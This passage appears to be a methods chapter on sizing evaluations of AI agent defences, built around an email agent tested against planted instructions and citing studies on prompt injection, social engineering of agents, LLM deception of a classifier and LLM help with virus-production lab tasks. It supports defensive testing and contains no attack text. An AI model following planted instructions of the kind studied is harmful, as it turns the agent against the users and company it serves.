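Cost per run is usually skewed because a few runs go on far longer than the rest. For this reason, *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) reports medians for token counts, tool calls and running time. A median describes a typical run well, but a budget should be based on the mean. Suppose 95 of the email team's 100 runs cost 2 cents each and the other five, in which the agent got stuck in a loop, cost 60 cents each. The median is 2 cents and the mean is 4.9 cents. For 886 launched runs, budgeting by the median gives about $18, while the expected cost is about $43.

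### A trial with far fewer events than planned

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial whose planners assumed much higher event rates than they observed. The sample consisted of people instead of agent runs, but the arithmetic is the same. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

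Only 4 of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three. The power analysis had assumed 40.4% and 18.8%. On those assumptions, about 75 people per arm would have given 90% power with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey also guessed too high, at 27.0% and 12.0%.

The assumed rates came from simulations that combined a success rate for each task. The task rates for the internet arm were 53%, 58.5% and 42%, which multiply to 13.0%. The planners then assumed that people who succeeded at cell culture were also more likely to succeed at virus production, which raised the estimate to 18.8%. The cell culture assumption was close to the actual result, in which 55.3% of the internet arm succeeded at that task. Hong and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to cloning and virus production. The same problem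 arises when planning an experiment on any attack that requires several steps, because an error in the assumed rate for one step carries through to the final rate.

Whether the low event rate reduced the trial's power depends on whether the effect of LLMs is measured as a ratio of odds or as a difference in percentage points. The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed internet rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling. The planned rise from 18.8% to 40.4% multiplies the odds by 2.9, so power for roughly the same relative effect had fallen from 90% to 73%. If LLMs had instead added the planned 21.6 percentage points to the 6.6% rate, power would have been about 98% by the same kind of normal approximation.

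Hong and colleagues saw so few events that they replaced the planned test with Fisher's exact test before they learned which arm was which. The difference between arms was far from significant (p = 0.76). The completion rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that LLMs more than doubled the chance of completing the sequence. LLM users succeeded more often at cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059), where successes were common enough for a more informative comparison.

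The planners aimed to enrol 160 people, ten more than they needed, to allow for dropout. Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counted them as not completing the tasks, which preserved the random assignment but could only lower the completion rates.

With a starting rate of 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 150 people per arm, twice as many as it had, to detect a tripling of the odds with 90% power. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots to estimate the starting rate realistically.

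## Why do repeated runs of one scenario count for less than new scenarios?

Suppose the email team reaches the planned 354 runs per arm by giving each arm its own 20 scenarios and running each one 18 times. If scenarios differ as much as the pilot suggests, that study would have about 21% power instead of 80%. Running each scenario thousands of times would raise the power only to about 23%.

All runs of one scenario share an inbox, a task and a planted instruction. If the instruction is clumsy, the agent will ignore it almost every time, and the eighteenth run will add little to the first few. The team will know that instruction well but still know very little about the next one an attacker will write. This matters because the company wants to know whether the filter works against such attacks in general, not just in these 20 scenarios.

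### Variance between and within scenarios

The *variance* of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean, and the *standard deviation* is its square root. Outcomes in the pilot vary because scenarios have different event rates, and also because runs of the same scenario end differently by chance. Call the variance of the true rates across scenarios σb², and the average variance of outcomes within a scenario σw². With k scenarios and m runs of each, the variance of the overall event rate is

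σb²/k + σw²/(km)

Extra runs per scenario shrink only the second term, while extra scenarios shrink both.

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ (rho), is the share of the variance that lies between scenarios:

ρ = σb² / (σb² + σw²)

If ρ is 0, all scenarios have the same event rate, and a repeated run is as good as a run of a new scenario. If ρ is 1, each scenario always ends the same way, and repeats add nothing. Rewriting the variance in terms of ρ gives

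[(σb² + σw²) / (km)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first bracket is the variance that km independent runs would have. The second is the *design effect*, a term from survey research, where interviewing five people in one household usually gives less information than interviewing five in separate households. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent runs that would be equally precise.

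Repeated runs of one scenario are never worth more than 1/ρ independent runs, no matter how many a team does. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this limit to models that rate the same item repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings of an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt.

### Estimating ρ from the pilot

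Suppose the 12 events in the email pilot fell like this:

| Events in 5 runs | Number of scenarios |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |

If every scenario had a 12% event rate, only about 1 scenario in 70 would produce three or more events. The pilot had three such scenarios among 20, so the rates almost certainly differ between scenarios.

*Analysis of variance* turns this table into an estimate of ρ:

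1. For each scenario, square the distance between its rate and the overall 12%. Add these up, multiply by the 5 runs per scenario and divide by 19 (the number of scenarios minus one). This is the between-scenario mean square, B = 0.24.
2. For each run, square the distance between its outcome (0 or 1) and its own scenario's rate. Add these up and divide by 80 (20 scenarios times 4). This is the within-scenario mean square, W = 0.075, which estimates σw².
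3. Subtract W from B and divide by 5 to estimate σb². The result is 0.033.
4. Divide 0.033 by 0.033 + 0.075 to get ρ = 0.31, or roughly 0.3.

The subtraction in the third step matters because scenario averages would differ by chance even if all the true rates were equal. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) makes the same correction when it separates differences between agent configurations from run-to-run noise. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses the variance of the task averages without this correction. Omitting it makes little difference with the 64 runs per question that paper used for most models, but would raise ρ from 0.31 to 0.39 in the email pilot.

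With ρ at 0.3 and 5 runs per scenario, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The pilot's 100 runs therefore give about as much information as 45 independent runs, and the Wilson interval for the event rate widens from 7.0%–19.8% to 5.4%–24.5%.

The estimate of ρ is imprecise. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.55, and even that understates the uncertainty, because the method assumes normally distributed outcomes and these are zeros and ones.

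### Choosing the number of runs per scenario

To size the main study, the team takes the number of runs it would need if all runs were independent and multiplies it by the design effect. The figures in the table hold if ρ is 0.3 in both arms, each arm has its own scenarios, and writing a scenario costs as much as 20 runs.

| Runs per scenario | Design effect | Scenarios per arm | Runs per arm | Cost per arm (in runs) |
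|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 354 | 354 | 7,434 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 230 | 460 | 5,060 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 156 | 780 | 3,900 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 142 | 994 | 3,834 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 131 | 1,310 | 3,930 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 119 | 2,380 | 4,760 |

No number of repeats brings the requirement below 106 scenarios per arm, which is why the 20-scenario study fails.

The cheapest number of runs per scenario comes from minimising cost times variance. Each scenario costs its writing cost plus m times the cost of a run, and the variance per scenario is proportional to ρ + (1 − ρ)/m. The product is smallest when

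m = √[(scenario cost / run cost) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

For the email team, the best number of runs per scenario is √(20 × 0.7/0.3), or about 7. The team doesn't need to match this exactly, because the cost changes little between 5 and 10 runs. If new scenarios cost nothing extra and only the total number of runs is limited, it is best to run each scenario once. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, where the variance between questions is five times the variance within them. Running 100 questions 4 times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 questions 40 times each.

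With fewer repeats per scenario, an error in ρ also has less effect on the number of runs needed. As ρ goes from 0.12 to 0.55, a study with 2 runs per scenario needs about 400 to 550 runs per arm, while one with 10 needs about 730 to 2,100. With one run per scenario, the team doesn't need to know ρ.

These numbers would be too high for the paired design described earlier.

### Miller's clustered standard errors

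Miller proposed in 2024 that evaluators treat their questions as a random sample from a much larger population of questions. The score then estimates how the model would do across that population, and its variance has the same two parts as above, one from the choice of questions and one from chance in the answers. Adding questions reduces both parts. Asking each question K times and averaging the answers, which Miller calls resampling, reduces only the part due to chance in the answers.

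In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes ρ one third. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. No amount of repetition reduces it by more than two-thirds. Miller therefore advises repeating each question only enough times to make the remaining chance variance small compared with the variance between questions.

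Another of his examples compares two models on 198 questions. Raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The same number of answers spread over 1,980 different questions would lower it to about 4.2 points.

For questions that come in related groups, Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each score, adds up the results within each group and squares each group's total. The evaluator then adds up the squares, takes the square root and divides it by the number of scores to get the standard error. If the scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the squared totals are large and so is the standard error.

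In the email pilot, the groups are the scenarios. The clustered standard error is 4.8 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the calculation that treated the runs as independent. The design effect gives the same 4.8 points. The clustered method doesn't need a separate estimate of ρ, but it does need the data, so it is more useful for analysis than for planning.

Miller applied the method to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large, implying a ρ of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, it was only 1.10 times as large.

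Mustahsan and colleagues cite Miller and give the correct two-part variance, but their recommended confidence interval divides by the total number of runs as if the runs were all independent. With 64 runs per question and a ρ of 0.5, the true standard error for a claim about new questions would be 5.7 times the one their formula gives.

Clustered standard errors also become unreliable when there are few groups, because the variation between groups is estimated from only those groups. Qiu tested a similar method, the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 100 maths problems from 10 templates, 53% of the time with 40 coding tasks from two software repositories, and never when all 40 tasks came from one repository.

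### The hierarchical Bayesian alternative

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a different approach, which AISI researchers developed for evaluations with little data. Their software package fits one model to every level of an evaluation at once: repeated runs, test items, groups of items and broader domains. Each item has its own success rate, which the model treats as a draw from a distribution for the group. The model estimates both the item rates and their spread from the data.

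With *partial pooling*, the model estimates each item's rate partly from its own runs and partly from the other items. A simple version for the email pilot gives a weight of about 69% to the rate in a scenario's own five runs and 31% to the overall rate, which is 12%. The resulting estimates are more plausible than the raw rates. A scenario with three events in five runs gets an estimate of 45% instead of 60%, and one with no events gets about 4% instead of zero.

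Luettgau and colleagues object that Miller's methods rely on large samples, while some agent tasks cost hundreds of dollars per attempt. They also object to averaging repeated runs before the analysis, because that discards information about how the runs varied. The second objection matters little for the email team. When every scenario has the same number of runs, the spread of the scenario averages already includes the variance both between scenarios and between runs, so the standard error of the overall rate is correct. The hierarchical model is more useful when some scenarios have many more runs than others, or when scenarios belong to several attack types that a team wants to compare.

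In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. Averaging over all items gives about 78%, because most of them are reasoning items. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains. Both figures are valid, but the first weights every item equally, while the second weights the two domains about equally. A security team with 200 scenarios of one attack type and 20 of another has to choose how to weight them, whichever statistical method it uses.

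The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary also describes an agent benchmark with ten repeats per task, where models solved many tasks either every time or never. A statistical model that allowed for extra variation between tasks fitted these results better than one that didn't.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares the hierarchical model with three simpler approaches, including the cluster bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability helps when data are scarce, but it doesn't by itself show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior also makes estimates stable.

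The method requires more skill, because the user has to choose priors and check that the fitting procedure worked. A claim that two models are equivalent also needs a stated margin, such as a difference of less than 3 percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues suggest treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, but this can easily happen just because one model has had few runs and its interval is wide.

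### Scenarios that share a source

If a team tried to save money by writing 23 templates and having a program vary the names, amounts and wording to produce 230 scenarios, those scenarios wouldn't be independent either. Qiu studied this kind of clustering in mathematics and coding benchmarks, using ρ to measure the similarity between different problems from one source rather than between repeated runs of one problem.

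GSM-Symbolic contains school maths problems that share templates and differ in details such as the numbers. Qiu tested a small mathematics model on it and found a ρ of 0.74 between problems from the same template. At that value, the 230 scenarios from 23 templates would provide about as much information as 30 independent ones. In SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, ρ between tasks from the same repository was only 0.037.

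Qiu then kept the number of maths problems at 100 and drew them from fewer and fewer templates:

| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.65 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.88 |
| 20 | 5 | 6.62 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.24 |

The ordinary confidence interval stayed about equally wide throughout, so an evaluator could not have told from it that the score had become more than three times as variable.

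#### Checking the predictions

Qiu mainly asked whether a pilot can predict this increase. For GSM-Symbolic, the pilot used templates derived from 15 original questions, and the check used templates from the other 85. Over 20 random splits, drawing from 10 templates multiplied the standard deviation by a median of 3.52, compared with a median prediction of 3.49. Predictions from single splits were off by −13% to +16%.

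For SWE-bench, public results from 10 earlier coding agents predicted the typical increase for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. All the agents attempted the same 500 tasks, so this tests whether predictions carry over to new agents, not to new tasks. The value of ρ varied across agents, mostly between 0.007 and 0.073.

The simple design effect predicts a factor of only 2.77 for the maths problems. It assumes an unlimited supply of sources, but Qiu's comparison sample of 100 templates included a large share of those available. Drawing t of T available sources without replacement multiplies the variance between sources by 1 − t/T, the *finite-population correction*. Without this correction, the predictions were 13–21% too low for GSM-Symbolic and 25–35% too high for SWE-bench.

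The finite population correction applies only if the claim is about the finite set from which the scenarios were sampled. If the email team tested 20 attacks from a list of 25 and reported on that list, the correction would reduce the between-attack part of the estimate's variance to a fifth. It doesn't apply to a claim about future attacks, because attackers can write new ones.

Even if the formula predicts the extra variance well, that doesn't prove that shared sources cause it. Qiu grouped the problems in a third benchmark, MATH-500, by subject and difficulty, and the formula predicted reasonably well how changing the mix of groups would affect the variance. When every sample had the same mix, the extra variance disappeared. The email team could fix the proportion of each attack type in advance, then estimate ρ from the differences that remain within types.

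#### Small pilots and shared questions

Smaller pilots gave less reliable predictions. For GSM-Symbolic, errors typically ranged from −11% to +16% with 15 original questions, and from −38% to +20% with 6. A pilot with 24 questions was no better than one with 15, and Qiu recommends at least 15 sources. The email pilot's 20 scenarios meet that minimum if each one is a separate source.

Qiu's first analysis also leaked versions of its pilot questions into the data meant for checking the predictions. GSM-Symbolic has three difficulty levels, all based on the same 100 questions. Qiu split the templates separately at each level, so most pilot questions also appeared in the checking data in a different version. When Qiu repeated the analysis with a clean split by original question, the results for the average success rate hardly changed, but those for *pass@16*, the chance that at least one of 16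 attempts succeeds, got worse. The leak had made them look better than they were, though part of the drop may have come from the clean pilot having fewer distinct questions. A security team that creates its pilot and main scenarios by rewording the same attacks would have the same leak.

The pilot didn't make pass@16 intervals reliable, even with the leak. For the average success rate, multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect restored coverage to 93–98% on samples drawn from few templates. For pass@16, the same correction with the clean split gave only 85% coverage with 20 templates and 76% with 10. This matters for security, where a common question is whether an attacker succeeds at least once in many attempts. The email team avoids this problem because it reports the rate per run.

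The GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560 model calls, while one full evaluation took 1,600. A pilot of that size isn't worth running just to plan one evaluation, but it can be worthwhile if a team reuses its estimate of ρ for many model versions. For SWE-bench, the pilot needed no new model calls because earlier results were already public.

### Published values of ρ

Mustahsan and colleagues reported ρ for repeated runs of agents on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require reasoning and tools. Values ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, with the lowest from GPT-4o on the hardest tasks, where it succeeded 6.6% of the time. They describe a high ρ as good reliability because the agent behaves consistently on each task, but it is a drawback when planning an experiment because repeated runs add less information.

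*Who Gets Named* (2026) studied which people language models name in their answers. It collected 20 answers per prompt, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt (ρ) was 0.258, so its 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, generates about 45 questions from each rule. Its ρ was about 0.9, so the benchmark gave as much information as about 130 independent questions, too few to distinguish three leading models.

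| Study | Observations grouped together | ρ | Design effect with 5 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | Runs of one agent task | 0.30–0.77 | 2.2–4.1 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, FRAMES | Runs of one retrieval question | 0.50–0.71 | 3.0–3.8 |
| *Who Gets Named* | Answers to one prompt | 0.26 | 2.0 |
| Qiu, GSM-Symbolic | Problems from one template | 0.74 | 4.0 |
| Qiu, SWE-bench Verified | Tasks from one repository | 0.037 | 1.1 |
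| *DiagnosticIQ* | Questions from one rule | 0.87–0.91 | 4.5–4.7 |

None of these are security benchmarks, and security researchers seldom publish ρ. Their published results suggest that it is often high. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, found that attack success on chat models varied 2.7 times as much between prompts as between temperature settings for the same prompt. *Decision Hijacking* (2026), a study of planted instructions, tested 510 cases in three separate rounds of five calls each. In 506 of the cases, the system chose the attacker's target equally often in all three rounds, so the repeats added almost no information.

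*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) repeated six combinations of model and attack setting three times each. The standard deviation of the attack success rate between repeats averaged 7.1 percentage points. Because the repeats used the same scenarios, this figure doesn't measure how much the rate would change with new ones.

Those results still allow a rough estimate of ρ. The reported percentages are consistent with sets of 10 and 6 scenarios. With sets of those sizes, only about 30% of the total variance would come from run-to-run chance, which would put ρ near 0.7. Because there were only three repeats per combination, the true value could be much lower or somewhat higher. If ρ were 0.7 for the email agent, the main study would need about 600 runs per arm with 2 runs per scenario, and about 2,580 with 10 runs per scenario.

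## Should the study be sized for the effect the pilot saw?

The email team planned for its smallest effect of interest, a drop from 12% to 6%. Many researchers instead run a pilot of both arms and put the observed difference into the sample-size formula. Suppose the email team had done this with 100 runs per arm, and the filter actually halves the event rate. If the pilot produced 12 events without the filter and 4 with it, the team would plan a main study of 177 runs per arm. That study would have about 51% power to detect the filter's actual effect, instead of the intended 80%.

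### A noisy planning value

The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so a small error in the gap becomes a large error in the number of runs. The table shows the plans that would result if the unfiltered arm stayed at 12 events and only the filtered arm's count varied.

| Events with the filter | Observed gap (points) | Planned runs per arm | Power for the true 6-point drop |
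|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99 | 32% |
| 4 | 8 | 177 | 51% |
| 6 | 6 | 354 | 80% |
| 8 | 4 | 880 | 99% |
| 10 | 2 | 3,839 | nearly 100% |

With a true rate of 6%, the filtered arm has 4 events or fewer in 28% of pilots and 8 or more in 25%. So over half of pilots lead to a planned study that is either at most half the right size or at least about 2.5 times the right size. In practice the unfiltered count varies too, which makes the plans even less reliable.

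These errors don't cancel out, because teams react to them differently. A team told it needs 99 runs per arm will probably go ahead, while one told it needs 3,839 will probably give up.

### Continuing only after a promising pilot

Kraemer and colleagues (2006), in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations*, warned clinical researchers against sizing a study for the effect its pilot saw. When researchers use a pilot to decide both whether to run a study and how large to make it, they argue, the most likely outcomes are that worthwhile studies are abandoned and that the remaining studies are underpowered. They still see many good uses for pilots.

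Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, simulated planning a main study from a pilot's estimate and found two sources of bias. The first is the use of eta squared, the share of the variation in a sample that the treatment accounts for. It tends to be too high in small samples, and they recommend against planning with it. This doesn't affect the email team, because the difference between two observed event rates is right on average. The team is exposed to the second source, which they call *follow-up bias*. Researchers have a maximum sample size, and they run the main study only if the size calculated from the pilot's estimate fits within it. The pilots that pass are disproportionately those that overestimated the effect. In the simulations, main studies planned from small pilots fell short of the intended power even without publication bias.

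Suppose the email company will pay for at most 400 runs per arm, and the team drops the filter whenever the calculated sample size is larger. By the normal approximation, the team would drop this useful filter after about 46% of pilots. In the pilots that led to a main study, the observed gap would average about 9 points instead of the true 6, and the main studies would average only about 50% power. Overall, the team would get a significant result for the filter just over a quarter of the time. If it had skipped the filtered pilot and run 354 per arm, it would have had an 80% chance of a significant result.

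The selection is stricter if the team continues only after a significant pilot. With 100 runs per arm, a gap must be about 8 points to be significant, so every team that continues plans for an effect that is too large.

Some researchers still plan this way. The protocol for a trial of fluoridated bottled water, *Effect of bottled fluoridated water to prevent dental caries in primary teeth*, sets out three rules for deciding on a later, definitive trial. If the pilot's estimated effect is zero or negative, there should be no definitive trial. If the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval is below the smallest effect that matters for public health, a definitive trial is probably not justified. Otherwise it should go ahead, with a sample size based on the pilot's estimate. The second rule is reasonable because it tests whether the data make a worthwhile effect implausible, though if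 a filter truly cuts the rate by 6 points and the threshold is also 6 points, it would wrongly stop the team about 20% of the time. But the third rule still bases the sample size on a noisy estimate.

Published effects can be even more misleading than a team's own pilot. In *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, Simonsohn (2013) points out that journals mostly publish significant results, so published effects are too large on average. In the email example, the true drop is 6 points, but significant results from 100 runs per arm show a drop of about 10 points on average. A team that planned a replication to detect that larger drop would use 99 runs per arm and have no more power than the original studies.

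### Power analysis as estimation

Liu and Yamamoto (2026) argue more generally, in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?*, that when the effect size in a power calculation comes from data, the calculated power and sample size are also estimates, with errors that researchers should report. Of 580 studies preregistered on the Open Science Framework in 2024 with some explanation of sample size, 84 took the effect size from a pilot or an earlier study, and another 246 gave no source for their inputs.

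They simulated pilots of various sizes. In one typical case for political science, researchers use a pilot of 50 people to plan a study of 900, and the true effect is a quarter of a standard deviation. The study's true power is about 96%, but the pilot estimates of power averaged about 20 percentage points too low, with a standard error of about 35 points. For other effects and sample sizes, the estimates were too high on average, and a researcher can't tell which way they are biased without knowing the true effect. Standard bias corrections didn't help.

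A pilot's estimate of the required sample size is less reliable. It depends on one divided by the square of the observed effect, which can by chance be very close to zero. Liu and Yamamoto prove that the average estimated sample size is therefore infinite, even if the pilot's estimate of the effect is accurate on average.

Their simulated sample sizes look too scattered, though. For a true effect of 0.125 standard deviations, the study needs about 2,000 people. For pilots of 100 people, they report a median estimated sample size of 112, with 90% of estimates between 12 and 7,109. By their formula, a pilot of that size estimates the effect with a standard error of 0.2, but the effects they list imply about 0.8. They may have forgotten to divide by the outcome's standard deviation, which was 4 in the simulation. With a standard error of 0.2, the median is about 1,200 and the 90% range is roughly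 150 to 135,000. That range is still useless for planning, so their conclusion about small pilots holds. But their result for a pilot of 5,000 people is too pessimistic, because the range there should be about 1,100 to 5,100. This error matters less in practice, since there is no need for a pilot larger than the main study.

The same paper points out a circularity in planning from "promising" pilots. If the pilot's effect is z standard errors from zero, the formula for 80% power always gives a main study 7.85/z² times as large as the pilot. If the email team continues only when z is between 1 and 2, the main study will have between 196 and 785 runs per arm, and the team can work that out before running the pilot. If it requires a significant pilot result, the main study can never have more than 204 runs per arm, whatever the filter's true effect.

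Liu and Yamamoto advise researchers to choose the effect on substantive grounds and use the pilot to estimate other quantities, such as the standard deviation of the outcome. NCCIH's *Pilot Studies*, guidance from a US government health research centre, also lists estimating effect sizes for power calculations among the common misuses of pilots. According to Boston University's *Design considerations for pilot studies in clinical and translational research* (2018), Kraemer suggests taking only the control group's figures from the pilot and adding a clinically meaningful effect to them, much as the email team did.

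### What to plan for instead

There are at least four alternatives to sizing the study for the observed effect. The table shows each one applied to the pilot with 12 events in one arm and 4 in the other.

| Planning value | Gap planned for (points) | Runs per arm | Power for the true 6-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed pilot effect | 8 | 177 | 51% |
| Smallest effect of interest | 6 | 354 | 80% |
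| Shrunken pilot effect | 5 | 536 | 93% |
| Lower 80% confidence limit | 4.8 | 586 | 95% |
| 80% assurance | 3, 6 or 9 | about 520 | 92% |

**The smallest effect of interest** doesn't change with a lucky or unlucky pilot. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025) recommends it over effects from small pilots. However, the study may be larger than necessary. If the filter actually cuts the rate from 12% to 3%, 135 runs per arm would be enough. Critics also say that the smallest effect of interest is hard to identify, and that researchers can pick one that fits their budget.

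**A shrunken pilot effect** is the observed effect moved towards zero to allow for noise. Some researchers halve it, which is simple but arbitrary. A more principled method takes into account how large such effects usually are. Suppose the team expects filter effects to scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. The pilot's standard error is 3.8 points, so the team keeps 5²/(5² + 3.8²), or about 63%, of the observed 8 points, which gives about 5 points. If the standard deviation were 3 points, the planned gap would be about 3 points and the study would need over 1,500 runs per arm. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation, which the team can't get from the pilot. Anderson and colleagues (2017) offer a related correction for both publication bias and uncertainty, with free software called BUCSS.

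**A lower confidence limit** can replace the pilot's estimate, an approach Schubert and colleagues call a safeguard power analysis. With a one-sided 80% limit, the 8-point gap becomes 4.8 points. With the lower end of the 95% interval, the gap would be about half a point, and the main study would need around 50,000 runs per arm. A pilot with 9 filtered events would have an 80% limit below zero, so it would not give a sample size. The method protects against an optimistic estimate, but it can also bring back follow-up bias, because a team that gets a sample size beyond its budget will be tempted to stop.

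**Assurance** is power averaged over a distribution of plausible effects:

assurance = sum of (probability of each effect × power for that effect)

Suppose the team gives a 25% chance to a 3-point drop, 50% to a 6-point drop and 25% to a 9-point drop. With 354 runs per arm, power is 26%, 80% and nearly 100% for the three drops, so the assurance, which is the average power weighted by these chances, is 71%. Raising the assurance to 80% takes about 520 runs per arm. The earlier calculation averaged power over possible baseline rates in the same way.

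Assurance is the probability that the study will succeed, which a budget holder often wants to know. However, if the team thinks there is a 25% chance that the filter does nothing, assurance can barely exceed 75% with any number of runs, so a target of 80% is unreachable. Because assurance is an average, it can also hide low power for a small effect that matters. At 520 runs per arm, the study would still miss a 3-point drop about two times in three. The team could take the distribution of effects from the pilot instead of inventing one, but a pilot that overstated the effect by chance would then mislead the team again.

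The email team can say how large an effect would matter, so the smallest effect of interest is the best value for it to plan around. Assurance is a useful second calculation, particularly if the team has results from several similar filters.

### Does anyone know the smallest effect of interest in security?

There is no accepted minimum for the drop in attack success that matters, such as 6 points rather than 5. A universal figure is unlikely to appear, because the same drop can matter a lot to one company and not at all to another. Researchers can still base a minimum on a particular decision.

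Suppose again that the agent receives 1,000 malicious emails a month, and that a successful attack costs the company $100 on average. Each percentage point off the event rate prevents 10 attacks and saves $1,000 a month. The filter costs $4,000 a month, including the staff time spent releasing legitimate emails it blocked by mistake. A 4-point drop would therefore only cover the cost. The company doesn't want to change its systems for less than $2,000 a month in net savings, so the smallest effect of interest is 6 points. In general,

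smallest effect = (cost of the defence + smallest worthwhile net saving) / (number of attacks × loss per attack)

The team should not size the study to detect the 4-point break-even drop, because a company that missed a drop of exactly that size would lose nothing. The break-even figure is still needed to interpret the results. With 354 runs per arm, an observed drop of 4.5 points would be significant, but its confidence interval would extend from near zero to almost 9 points. Because that interval includes values both below and above 4 points, the company could conclude that the filter probably works but not whether it pays for itself.

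The loss per attack is the least certain input. If it's $200, the smallest effect of interest falls to 3 points and the study needs 1,636 runs per arm. If it's $50, the filter would have to stop every attack to be worthwhile, and the company may not need a study to reject the filter. The result is still uncertain, but it depends on quantities that the company's finance and security staff can debate.

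It also assumes that losses grow in proportion to successful attacks. A determined attacker may need only one success. With 20 independent attempts at a 12% event rate, the chance of at least one success is 92%, and at 6% it is still 71%. A company facing such an attacker might reasonably see no value in halving the rate. The filter would have to reduce the event rate to about 0.5% to cut the chance of any success in 20 attempts to 10%. Telling 0.5% from 12% takes only 66 runs per arm, but showing that the filtered rate is that low takes far more.

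A team with no decision to work from can base its sample size on something other than power. *Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2022) describes six approaches, including planning for a desired accuracy and accepting what the available resources allow. Lakens asks researchers to explain how the data will be informative for their purpose. The email team would need 389 runs per arm for a 95% interval that extends 4 points either side of the estimated difference. A team with a fixed budget can report its minimum detectable effect and let readers judge whether that is small enough.

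### Power by simulation

The formulas so far compare two rates in simple designs. A real study might run each of 150 scenarios several times in both arms, with a filter that works much better on some attacks than on others, and analyse the results with a hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model. No simple formula covers that. The team can instead simulate the study many times on a computer and count how often it detects the effect:

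1. Fit a statistical model to the pilot data. For the email team, the model would include the unfiltered event rate and how much it varies between scenarios.
2. Add the effect the study should detect, such as a drop of 6 points. If the pilot had a filtered arm, don't copy its effect into the model.
3. Choose a number of scenarios and a number of runs per scenario. Draw a true rate for each simulated scenario, then draw an event or no event for each run.
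4. Remove some runs at random to imitate crashes and exclusions, and apply exactly the test planned for the main study.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times. The share of simulated studies with a significant result is the estimated power.
6. Set the effect to zero and repeat. At a 5% significance level, about 5% of the simulated studies should be significant.
7. Change the number of scenarios or runs until the power is high enough, then repeat with less favourable values for whatever the pilot estimated poorly.

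With 1,000 simulations, an estimated power of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. This margin covers only the randomness of the simulation, so even a million runs won't correct an error in the model being simulated.

Step 6 can catch a serious mistake in the analysis. Suppose the team uses the earlier design, with 20 scenarios per arm run 18 times each, and tests the runs as if they were independent. With the pilot's intraclass correlation, about 43% of studies of a useless filter would find a significant effect. In a power simulation without the zero-effect check, this mistake would look like extra power.

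Researchers can write such a simulation in a few dozen lines of code, and packages exist for common cases. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) introduces sk-power, an open-source Python library that simulates language-model evaluations, estimates minimum detectable effects and assesses how reliable a reported improvement is.

### A deception study planned by simulation

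Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues used nearly this whole procedure in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (October 2026). They compared how well people and a language model, Llama 3.3, could fool a classifier trained to tell true stories from invented ones. Each attacker received a statement and rewrote it up to ten times, trying to make a lie look true or a truth look like a lie. After each attempt, the attacker saw the classifier's verdict and confidence. An attack sequence was one attacker's series of attempts on one statement.

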